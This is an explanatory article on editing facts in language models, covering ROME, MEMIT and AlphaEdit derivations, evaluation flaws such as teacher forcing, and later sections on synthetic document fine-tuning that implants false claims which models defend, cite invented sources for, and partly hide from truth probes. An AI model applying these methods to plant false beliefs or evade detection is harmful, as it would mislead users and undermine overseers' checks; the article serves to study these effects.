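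The final step changes $W$ into a new matrix $W'$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the other pairs as little as possible. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME assumes that training left $W$ as the best fit to these pairs, meaning that it minimizes the total squared error $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top$$

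The new matrix has to minimize the same error while meeting the condition $W'k_* = v_*$ exactly. The condition adds one term, which contains an unknown column of numbers $\Lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier):

$$W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Write $C$ for $KK^\top$. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Multiplying on the right by the inverse of $C$, which is symmetric, gives the ROME update:

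$$W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

To find $\Lambda$, apply both sides to $k_*$. The left side must equal $v_*$, so

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The top of the fraction is the gap between the value the engineer wants and the value the layer currently returns. The bottom is a single number that scales the change so that it closes the gap exactly.

$C$ measures how strongly existing keys use each direction. Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned in training, so ROME estimates $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ steers the change towards directions that other keys rarely use. The change is one column of numbers times one row, called a rank-one matrix, which is why the method's full name is Rank-One Model Editing.

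Now take another subject with key $k_2$. Its value changes by

$$(W' - W)k_2 = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_2}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is the share of the edit that reaches the other subject. Suppose each key has only two numbers and $C$ is the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every key unchanged. Norvale's key is $(1, 0)$, and Halvik, another invented ferry company, has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. The share is then 0.6, so Halvik's value moves 60% as far as Norvale's in the same direction, and the model may start to name Osei as the head of Halvik too.

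Sometimes the engineer wants an edit to spread, since a fact changed in English should also change in other languages. Verma and colleagues used this formula to study translations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the key for the German version of a fact received about 40% of the change at the best layer. The keys for Hindi and Urdu received less than 8% at any layer. The formula depends only on how much the keys overlap, so an edit can affect a question about a rival company more than it affects the original question asked in Hindi.

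### Many facts: MEMIT

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, drops the demand that every new pair fit exactly and minimizes one combined error:

$$\lVert W'K_0 - V_0\rVert^2 + \lVert W'K_1 - V_1\rVert^2$$

$K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the old keys and values, and $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new ones. The derivation follows the same lines as before. Write the condition for the best fit to all the pairs, subtract the condition for the old pairs, and solve for the change $\Delta = W' - W$:

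$$\Delta = RK_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

Each column of $R$ is the gap for one edit. $C_0$ stands for $K_0K_0^\top$, which MEMIT estimates by averaging $kk^\top$ over sample text and multiplying the average by $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives the old pairs more weight, and Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value.

If $C_0 = 0.25\,I$ in the two-dimensional example, MEMIT gives Norvale 80% of the change the engineer wanted and Halvik 48%. Raising $\lambda$ would lower both percentages.

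MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, from 3 to 8 in GPT-J, because smaller changes to any one matrix tend to do less harm. It first calculates a target for the hidden state after layer 8 that would make the model answer "Daniel Osei". The edit to layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current state and that target, the edit to layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the edit to layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each step because changing one layer alters the input to all later ones.

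### Protecting other keys: AlphaEdit

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the compromise between old and new facts. Their method allows a change only in directions that the protected keys don't use. They fill $K_0$ with the keys of 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia and compute a projection matrix $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$. If the change has the form $\Delta P$, then

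$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and every protected key still returns exactly its old value. The full update is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to leave alone, and $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show how the three methods are related. If the new facts count infinitely more than the old ones, MEMIT's objective gives ROME. If the old facts count infinitely more, it leads to AlphaEdit's restriction.

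Suppose the engineer protects Halvik in the two-dimensional example. Leaving aside the penalty on size, the change can use only the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to Halvik's key. Norvale's key has a component of only 0.8 of its length in that direction, so the change has to be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large to have its full effect on Norvale. The row that multiplies each key goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -0.75)$.

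| Subject | Key | Share of the change, Halvik unprotected | Share of the change, Halvik protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norvale | (1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Halvik | (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | 0% |
| A third subject | (0, 1) | 0% | −75% |

The edit now leaves Halvik unchanged, but it shifts a third subject, which it had not affected before, three quarters as far in the opposite direction. Protecting that subject too would make the edit impossible, because protecting two different keys uses up both dimensions.

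Real keys are much longer, with 14,336 numbers in Llama 3 8B, so a few hundred protected keys leave most directions free. But 100,000 keys outnumber the dimensions about seven to one. If only a tenth of the length of Norvale's key lay in free directions, the change would have to be ten times as large. If none did, no change could both protect the old keys and make the edit. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, point out that real keys typically leave no direction free.

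AlphaEdit gets around this by treating a direction as free if the protected keys have only small components along it, as measured by an eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^\top$ of 0.01 or less. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and each edit slightly shifts the protected values. In tests of 2,000 successive edits, Liu, Liu and Li found that these shifts accumulated and often exceeded those from MEMIT.

*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual threshold protects only a few dozen directions in Llama 3 8B. Switching the projection off barely changed the quality of the edits, so most of AlphaEdit's stability seems to come from the penalty on large changes. When the threshold was lowered to protect more directions, unrelated answers changed less but edits failed much more often, which is the same trade-off as in the two-dimensional example. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*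 (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the method's main editing scores and found it stable up to 3,000 edits, with performance falling after about 5,000.

The sample is also small, since 100,000 facts can cover fewer than one in a thousand of Wikidata's items. A fact about an obscure ferry company is protected only to the extent that its key points in the same directions as keys in the sample.

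### Editing by training

Learned editors replace the formula with a second network. MEND, for example, starts from the gradient, which describes how ordinary training would shift the weights to make "Daniel Osei" more likely. Its network converts the gradient into a more selective change. Yang and colleagues note that the results depend on the editor's capacity and training examples.

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs neither a key nor a special editor. The following procedure, applied here to Norvale, comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025).

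1. The researchers start with a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true. It might say that Keller retired in March, that the board chose Osei from the freight division, and that Osei plans to replace two ships.
2. A language model lists types of document that could mention these events, such as news articles and textbooks. It then proposes ideas for each type, writes the documents in full, and criticizes and revises them.
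3. A program puts the same short tag at the start of every document and masks it during training. The model reads the tag, but its failure to predict the tag doesn't affect the weights.
4. The researchers mix about 40,000 of these documents with the same number of ordinary web texts.
5. They train the model to predict the next word of this mixture, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to limit which changes are possible.

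The universe context addresses part of the problem of many possible worlds. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a false law under which gravity weakens with the cube of distance. A single-sentence edit leaves open whether the model should then conclude that a year has a different length, but a universe context can settle this. To compare their procedure with AlphaEdit, Slocum and colleagues had to break each universe context into separate claims, each with a subject, an old object and a new object.

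Without the tag and the web text, the trained model tended to bring up the new claim in answers to unrelated questions. The tag probably helps because the model can learn to expect such material only after the tag, while the web text trains it on everything else.

LoRA freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains an addition $BA$, where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. If $W$ has 8,192 rows and columns and the narrow side is 16, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million. With a narrow side of one, $BA$ would have the same form as a ROME update, but ROME calculates its numbers from one key and one value, while LoRA's come from training on thousands of varied documents. Slocum and colleagues found that variety in the documents helped the model apply a new claim more widely.

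The technique is already part of commercial training. Anthropic reports using it on Claude, with documents that fit Claude's constitution, the text that sets out how it should behave. The aim is to shape Claude's behavior, which is a much broader goal than updating the name of a chief executive.

### What the edit leaves out

An edit doesn't record a fact's source because the editing methods have no place to put it. ROME reduces Norvale's press release about Osei to $k_*$ and $v_*$, with no term for who issued it or when. MEMIT and AlphaEdit use longer lists of the same pairs, and a learned editor starts from a question and an answer. Synthetic documents can contain dates and publishers, but a language model invented those details. If a user later asks for a source, a model trained on these documents could cite a news article that doesn't exist.

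An edit can leave traces in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of a ROME update can help identify the layer it changed, and the altered matrix can help identify the relation. An auditor might then work out that somebody had edited the name of a company's chief executive, but could not recover the source of the new name, such as a press release.

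Losing the reason for the change can also make answers wrong. If Keller retired in March, the correct answer to "Who ran Norvale last year?" is still Keller. If the model was mistaken and Osei had run the company for years, the correct answer is Osei. ROME would receive the same prompt and the same new name in both cases, so it would make the same change to the weights. A universe context can describe Keller's retirement, and the model may learn the difference from that description, but nothing links the description to the actual announcement. An operator who wants to keep the source, the date and the reason has to record them in a log outside the model.

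## Whether an edited fact is used as knowledge

Anyone who knows that Lily-Rose Depp is Johnny Depp's daughter, and then learns that Jack Depp is his son, can work out that Jack and Lily-Rose are siblings. A model edited to record who Jack's father is may fail to do this. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use the term "ripple effect" for the other facts that must change when one fact changes. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum and the language Romans speak, whereas giving the musician Prince another brother would change little outside his family.

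### The RippleEdits benchmark

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a set of 4,000 edits, to measure ripple effects. Half are facts that had recently appeared in Wikidata. The rest are false, such as "the capital of France is London", and half of the false ones are about subjects with heavily read Wikipedia pages. For each edit, a program used hand-written rules to generate about 19 to 27 further questions of six kinds. The examples below use an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

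| Kind of question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
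| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The scoring favoured the editing methods. Cohen and colleagues kept only edits that had worked on the edited question, and only follow-up questions for which the model already held the necessary facts. They let the model write up to 20 tokens and accepted any answer that contained the right name. Even so, average scores for ROME, MEMIT and the learned editor MEND ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the type of edit. Nearly all edits carried over to other names for the subject, but scores on the other kinds of question were mostly much lower. With ROME on GPT-2, the model answered 27% of the logical questions and 38% of each kind of compositional question correctly.

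ROME on GPT-2 also scored 38% on relation specificity, which is more worrying because this test uses questions about the same subject whose answers should have stayed the same. The model had answered all of them correctly before the edit, so it got more than half of them wrong afterwards. If the same happened with Norvale, a user who asked about its headquarters after the model was edited to name the new chief executive could get a wrong answer, even though the model had answered correctly before.

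When an edit fails to carry over to related facts, the model often makes a new error instead of repeating the old answer. Cohen and colleagues also read 200 wrong answers for each combination of method and model. After ROME edits to LLaMA, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, about a fifth of the wrong answers were the old answer. In 45% the model wrote something like "unknown", and in the remaining third or so it gave another wrong name or unrelated text.

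The researchers compared ROME with a method that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact at the start of the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On average, the prompt method beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights. When the edits concerned popular subjects, LLaMA still answered 78% of the relation-specificity questions correctly with the prompt, compared with 21% after ROME. The test was easy for the prompt method, though, because the right fact was supplied and didn't have to be found first.

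### Newer attempts to make edits spread

Part of the explanation is that the edit formula doesn't account for which facts follow from which. How much a ROME edit affects another fact depends on how much the two facts' keys overlap, and the keys for Jack Depp's parentage and Lily-Rose's siblings may overlap very little. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly attributes unwanted side effects to correlations among a model's internal representations, which need not match the way people connect facts. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) tests whether the similarity of two facts' gradients indicates that editing one will affect the other.

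A model also has to recall an edited fact early enough in the network to use it. To answer "Where did the chief executive of Norvale go to university?", the model has to identify Osei and then look up facts about Osei in later layers. If it identifies Osei too late, the layers that could have supplied the university have already run. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) calls this "hopping too late" and counters it by writing the same fact into several layers. Accuracy on two-step questions rose by 15.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 96%, which implies an increase from about 16% to about 32%.

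An engineer can also edit the linked facts directly. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) does this by treating all the changed facts along a chain of reasoning as one coordinated edit. On 200 questions of two to four steps, its method scored 9.4% higher than the best rival in relative terms, and its lead grew with the number of steps. But somebody has to list the linked facts first, which Pinter and Elhadad thought impractical. The test was also lenient, because a model could pass by making the new answer more probable than the old one, even if it gave a third answer.

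Richer training material seems to help more generally. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, models trained on stories that explain a change did clearly better on portability than models trained on the bare facts. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, found something similar in medicine. They took exam questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited in the correct answers, and then asked about new clinical scenarios that required the same knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, edited with AlphaEdit, correctly answered 44% of the edited questions from one exam and 31% of the new scenarios. Most other combinations of model and method also stayed below 50% on the edited questions. When Chen and colleagues had the model write out the reasoning behind each answer and edited that in instead, performance improved by up to 11.3%.

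Average scores on RippleEdits can still mislead when the models are newer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a rerun of 100 RippleEdits edits on several models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Between 18 and 99 of the edits passed the first check, depending on the model and method, and names that span several tokens caused trouble. The ripple scores cover only the edits that passed, so a method could fail the first check on four out of five edits and still have a respectable average.

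### Edits and the word "not"

Ripple questions require some reasoning, so a model might fail them because it reasons badly. Wei Liu and colleagues used a much simpler test in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* One of their edits changes a model's completion of "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" from "French" to "English". They then gave the edited model the same words followed by "not". A model that took English to be her mother tongue should avoid "English" here, but the edited models usually still wrote it.

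They tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets, in batches of 100. They also tried the reverse, editing in "is not English" and then asking with either "is" or "is not". The table shows how often Llama 3 gave the edited word ("English" in the example) after AlphaEdit edits from the dataset that contains the Darrieux case.

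| Text of the edit | Test sentence ends in "is" | Test sentence ends in "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| "… is English" | 95.6% | 73.1% |
| "… is not English" | 83.0% | 96.0% |

If the model had picked up the meaning of the edit, the 73.1% and the 83.0% would both be low. The other eight methods gave similar figures, from 67% to 77% when a positive edit was given a negative test and from 76% to 86% for the reverse. Wei Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. That is too strong, because on Wiki-Counterfact, Llama 3 completed "is not" with the edited word in only 4% to 8% of cases after a positive edit. The edits themselves also succeeded less often on that dataset, in 65% to 78% of cases.

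Their explanation is that editing finds a shortcut. In an adversarial attack on an image classifier, someone adds faint noise to a picture of a panda, and the program labels it a gibbon even though it still looks like a panda. The attacker needs only a small change that produces the wrong label. An editing method likewise searches for a small change that produces "English", and its objective doesn't cover cases where "English" would be wrong. The smallest such change may link "Darrieux" to "English" regardless of the words in between.

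The way locate-then-edit methods work makes this plausible. They take their key from the last token of the subject, and models such as Llama process text from left to right. At "Darrieux" the model has not yet reached "is" or "is not", so the key is the same in both sentences and the edited layer returns the same value. Only later processing could distinguish the two sentences, and the edit did not train that processing.

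It is less clear whether continuing a sentence after "is not" is a fair test. The sentence has no single right ending, as Wei Liu and colleagues acknowledge. People usually deny things that somebody might have believed, so "is not English but French" is a natural phrase in a text about a French actress who worked abroad, and an unedited model might write it too. The paper gives no figures for how the unedited models completed these sentences, so readers can't tell how much of the 73.1% came from the edit. Language models in general also tend to handle "not" badly.

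The reversed edit is better evidence. According to the dataset, the model completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French" before the edit. The edit was meant to rule out "English", but it made the model output "English". Operators might want to make such edits, for example to record that Ruth Keller is no longer the chief executive of Norvale. These results suggest that the edit could strengthen the model's link between Norvale and Keller.

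The true-or-false test avoids most of these difficulties. The tester asks the edited model whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true, and a successful edit should produce "true". Wei Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, so an edit got no credit for an answer the model already gave. After MEMIT edits from the Darrieux dataset, Llama 3 completed 98.2% of the sentences with the new answer but called only 64.6% of the matching statements true. For Qwen2.5 the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. In most combinations of model, method and dataset, the completion score was more than ten points above the true-or-false score, a gap that is hard to attribute to an ambiguous question. An edited model may thus name Osei as Norvale's chief executive and then answer "false" when asked whether Osei has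 the job. On Wiki-Counterfact, however, Llama 3 scored almost the same on both measures after AlphaEdit edits (65.4% and 65.8%), and in a few combinations where most edits had failed, the true-or-false score was higher.

### How testers scored the answers

Many papers report that edits succeed more than 95% of the time on the edited question itself, but part of that success comes from how testers scored the answers. The best-known problem is teacher forcing, in which testers give the model the correct earlier words of an answer when scoring each later word. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester joins the question and the correct answer into one text and reads all the model's predictions in a single pass.

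Let $x$ be the question and $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_m$ the tokens of the correct answer. Under teacher forcing, the model's prediction for token $j$ is

$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_a\ p(a \mid x,\ y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{j-1})$$

whereas a model in normal use has only its own earlier words to go on:

$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_a\ p(a \mid x,\ \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{j-1})$$

Edits are usually scored by the share of the new answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly. Suppose an edit changes a name from "Ruth Keller" to "Daniel Osei", each part of a name is one token, and the edited model still begins its answer with "Ruth". The tester marks that token wrong, replaces it with "Daniel", and has the model predict the next token. The model predicts "Osei" and scores 50%, but a user who asked the same question would have seen "Ruth Keller".

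In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the usual scoring of edits with a test of how edited models would answer in normal use. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question sets and edited in the right answers to the ones a model got wrong, one edit at a time. On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods averaged about 96% accuracy under the usual scoring, but 38.5% when the model answered as it would in normal use. In that second test, ROME scored 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2%, and GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, 1.2%.

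They then changed the usual scoring one step at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 of the questions. Each row of the table adds one change to those in the rows above it.

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| The prompt also contains task instructions | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| The model continues from its own words (no teacher forcing) | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Another model judges the answer as a whole | 78.3% | 70.4% |
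| The answer runs until the model stops | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Yang and colleagues mainly blame teacher forcing and cutting each answer to the length of the correct one. On these figures, cutting matters far more, since it inflates ROME's score by 23 points, compared with 8 for teacher forcing. Edited models often produce the right words and then keep writing. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, which would look odd to a user but not mislead them. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which contradicts itself and should count as a failure. The 38.5% therefore includes some answers, like the first, from which a user could still pick out the fact.

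Some researchers have since changed how they test edits. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats answers in the model's own words as a core measure and notes that existing methods often do well under teacher forcing and much worse without it. RippleEdits let models write freely from the start, so teacher forcing does not explain its low scores or the gaps between scores on the edited fact and scores on its consequences.

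### How deeply a model holds an implanted claim

The methods so far mostly insert one short statement into the model. Slocum and colleagues asked whether any method can make a model treat a new claim like something it learned in ordinary training. They call this "belief depth" and measure it by whether the model applies the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally similarly to true statements.

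The researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them by how plausible they would be to the model. For each claim, they compared three methods: a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), AlphaEdit (a locate-then-edit method), and synthetic document fine-tuning. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers used the most effective one.

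| Class of claim | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

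The researchers tested whether models used a false claim in related tasks, without asking about the claim itself. For the false claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another Claude model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and unclear answers were dropped. Models that had the claim in a prompt or had trained on the documents used it widely, but they used blatantly false claims less. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not use the claim.

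One implanted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology, the model trained on documents recommended it and cited "Dr. Elena Marconi's 2018 research", which a language model had invented for the training documents. The prompted model cited the same research. The AlphaEdit model gave a sensible, balanced answer that didn't mention the claim.

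Slocum and colleagues challenged models that had been given a false claim, either in a prompt or through training on documents. They told the models that someone had just trained them on something false and that they should answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find errors in text that repeated the claim, and had Claude argue against it over four turns. The prompted models often gave the claim up, but the trained models mostly kept it, except for some blatant falsehoods. One claim was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, when they had rejected it. After the warning about false training, the prompted model gave the true result, while the trained model replied that the amendment had passed "according to verified information".

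Longer reasoning also didn't consistently reduce belief in six of the false claims when tested in Qwen3 32B, a model built to reason before it answers. The model changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The trained models also tended to keep plausible claims when a wrong answer would cause harm. Blatantly false claims were less stable. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

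The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal numbers whether a statement is true. A probe trained on general knowledge tended to label the implanted claims true and the real facts false, whether the claims came from prompts or documents. A stricter probe searched for any single direction in those numbers that separated false implanted claims from true statements. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it detected most of the false claims, but it missed every document-trained claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may have picked up on quirks of the synthetic documents, such as their frequent words of surprise.

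AlphaEdit did poorly partly because of the task, since the method could take in each claim's background only as single statements. It would be better suited to a simple edit, such as a change of chief executive. But giving it more rewordings of each statement didn't consistently improve its results, and its failure to affect related tasks matches the low scores on RippleEdits.

It isn't clearly a fault that prompted models gave up their claims, since all 24 were false and a user would want a model to drop a falsehood under questioning. The experiment doesn't show how readily a model would drop a true update it had read in a press release, such as Osei's appointment.

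Deep implanting usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents before belief began to appear. The full set of 40,000 cost about $80 per claim to generate with one model and $16 with a cheaper one. Thede and colleagues counted 100,000 changed facts a month in Wikidata. At that rate, the documents alone would cost between $1.6 million and $8 million a month. For direct questions, paraphrases of the background text worked about as well as varied documents.

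Slocum and colleagues also tested warnings by putting a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The models still came to believe the plausible claims, and belief fell only for the blatantly false ones. An operator who trains a model on reports marked "unconfirmed" probably can't rely on the label to keep the model from believing them.

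### What this means for users

None of these experiments involved people using an edited model, so the consequences for users are an inference. After a shallow edit, answers are likely to depend on how the user asks. The model might name Osei when asked who runs Norvale, say it is false that Osei runs Norvale, and then address a draft letter to Keller. A user who asks only once has no sign that anything is wrong, while one who asks several times may notice the contradiction but can't tell from it which name is right.

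A deep edit removes the contradictions, which is an advantage if the new fact is true. But if the operator trained the model on a hoax about Norvale, the model would probably repeat the hoax consistently, use it in other tasks, and defend it with invented details. Models held plausible claims most firmly, and a change of chief executive is plausible. Asking the model to think again, a common way to check an answer, would probably help little.

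In the experiments, documents weakened the model's false belief more than arguments did. When Slocum and colleagues gave a trained model a detailed true account through a simulated web search, its belief in the false claim fell substantially. But for most kinds of claim, a false account from the same simulated search misled the unedited model to a similar degree. A user who doubts what the model says about Norvale would therefore do better to ask it to search than to argue with it, provided the search finds the real announcement.

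## What repeated edits do to the rest of the model

An operator who edits one fact will soon need to edit others, and damage too small to notice after one edit can ruin a model after a few hundred. Suppose each edit, whatever its subject, moves the stored value for the ferry company Halvik a thousandth of the way towards a wrong answer. A test with a few dozen questions would not catch this. After 1,000 edits in the same direction, the value would reach the wrong answer. If the directions were random, the edits would mostly cancel out, and the value would move only about 3% of that distance (√1,000 thousandths). Later edits also start from weights that earlier ones have disturbed, so errors can compound.

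Performance can collapse suddenly as edits accumulate. Ren and colleagues edited a long series of simple facts into Llama 3.1 8B. With ROME, the model correctly answered 73% of questions about the edited facts after 10 edits, 43% after 20 and 2% after 50. With MEMIT, it answered 71% correctly after 500 edits, but none after 1,000. The damage also extended to abilities unrelated to the edits. A DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of the problems in five sets of competition mathematics before editing, 51% after 10 ROME edits and none after 100. AlphaEdit left the score at 53% after 100 edits, while MEND reduced it to zero within 10.

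### The first warnings

Three papers documented these effects in 2024. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* found losses in reasoning and question answering, and attributed them to excessive changes in the weights. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* showed that a few edits, and sometimes a single ROME edit, could make a model collapse. *The Fall of ROME* traced the single-edit collapses to ROME's formula. For some subjects, usually those whose name opens the prompt, the formula's denominator can be close to zero, which makes the change to the weights enormous.

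Other damage leaves the model fluent, so users are less likely to notice it. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reported that existing methods preserved general abilities for only a few dozen edits, and that editing made even safety-trained models less safe. In *"Flex Tape Can't Fix That"* (2024), Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues found that edited models became less confident about facts concerning Asian, African and South American people. Their longer texts contained more sexism and xenophobia but still read coherently. Editing a person's citizenship or place of birth particularly damaged the model's knowledge of unrelated facts, such as the person's field of work.

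### Fragile directions

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. In Llama 3.1 8B a hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. They recorded these points for a large sample of n texts. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then gave them 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, each with a number σ that measures how widely the points spread along it. Along direction k, a typical point lies σₖ/√n from the average. If an edit moves the hidden state by $c_k$ in that direction, the move relative to normal variation is

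$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

An R of 0.01 means that the edit moved the state by 1% of its usual variation, and an R above 1 means that it moved the state by more than that variation.

The spread is extremely uneven. In layer 10 the largest σ is 302.6 and the smallest is 7.55 × 10⁻⁶, about forty million times smaller. Take a move of only c = 10⁻⁶ in the narrowest direction. With n = 1,000,

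$$R = \frac{\sqrt{1000} \times 10^{-6}}{7.55 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 4.2$$

so a shift of one millionth is four times the normal variation. This understates the effect, because σ grows with the number of texts and this value came from 100,000 of them. Putting the matching n into the formula gives an R of about 42. In the widest direction, the same shift gives an R of about one millionth.

If every edit pushes in the same direction, R grows in proportion to the number of edits, from 42 after one edit to 42,000 after a thousand. Ren and colleagues present this as the worst case. If the edits pushed in random directions, R would reach only about 1,300 after a thousand edits.

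The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't establish that fragile directions cause the collapse, partly because it assumes that the directions stay where they are. Ren and colleagues checked this in layer 30 with a score that is 1 when the edited and original directions line up. For the 2,000 strongest directions, many of them fairly weak, the score was 0.003 after one AlphaEdit edit, 0.94 after the second and 0.002 after the fourth. Accumulated damage would not disappear and return like this, so the score is probably not very informative about weak directions. Ren and colleagues accept that their assumption holds only briefly, and argue that drifting directions make the real damage worse.

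A high R also doesn't imply bad behavior. One edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit pushed R above 1 in at least 4,093 of the 4,096 directions in every layer from 5 to 30 for which the paper gives figures, yet the models still worked. One MEND edit to the same model did so in at most 14 directions, but the model collapsed soonest under MEND. Some of the measurements also look doubtful, because ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit make different changes but all had an average shift of 9.00 in layer 30, and their figures for layers 10 to 25 agree to two decimals. Something other than the edits, perhaps the way the states were recorded, may have produced much of that shift.

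Ren and colleagues also tested whether editing scores fall as R rises. For ROME and MEMIT, the rank correlations between R and reliability were −0.86 and −0.96, close to a perfect inverse relation (−1). But R and the damage both tend to grow with the number of edits, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. For AlphaEdit, R's correlation with reliability was only −0.20 and its correlation with generalization was positive (0.64), though neither was statistically significant. They suggest that AlphaEdit differs because it restricts where it writes. They call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis, which seems right.

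### Damage to the strongest directions

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, blame the opposite end of the scale. They apply the same decomposition to the weight matrix instead of the hidden states:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term takes the component of the input along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The matrix responds most strongly to inputs along the $v_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$.

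They first rebuilt the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 8B from the strongest terms alone. Terms that made up 5% of the sum of the σ values recovered 62.6% of the model's original performance on tasks from GLUE, a collection of short English tests such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Several of the tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would also do fairly well, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds.

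Their second test is more convincing. They added random disturbances of equal size to different groups of directions. Performance fell sharply when they disturbed the strongest groups but hardly changed when they disturbed the weakest. Then they made 2,000 MEMIT edits in rounds of 100. Performance held for about ten rounds and was almost gone by the twentieth. By then, the strongest directions had turned nearly 90 degrees. The two changes coincide only roughly, because their overall measure of the strong directions fell sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already declining.

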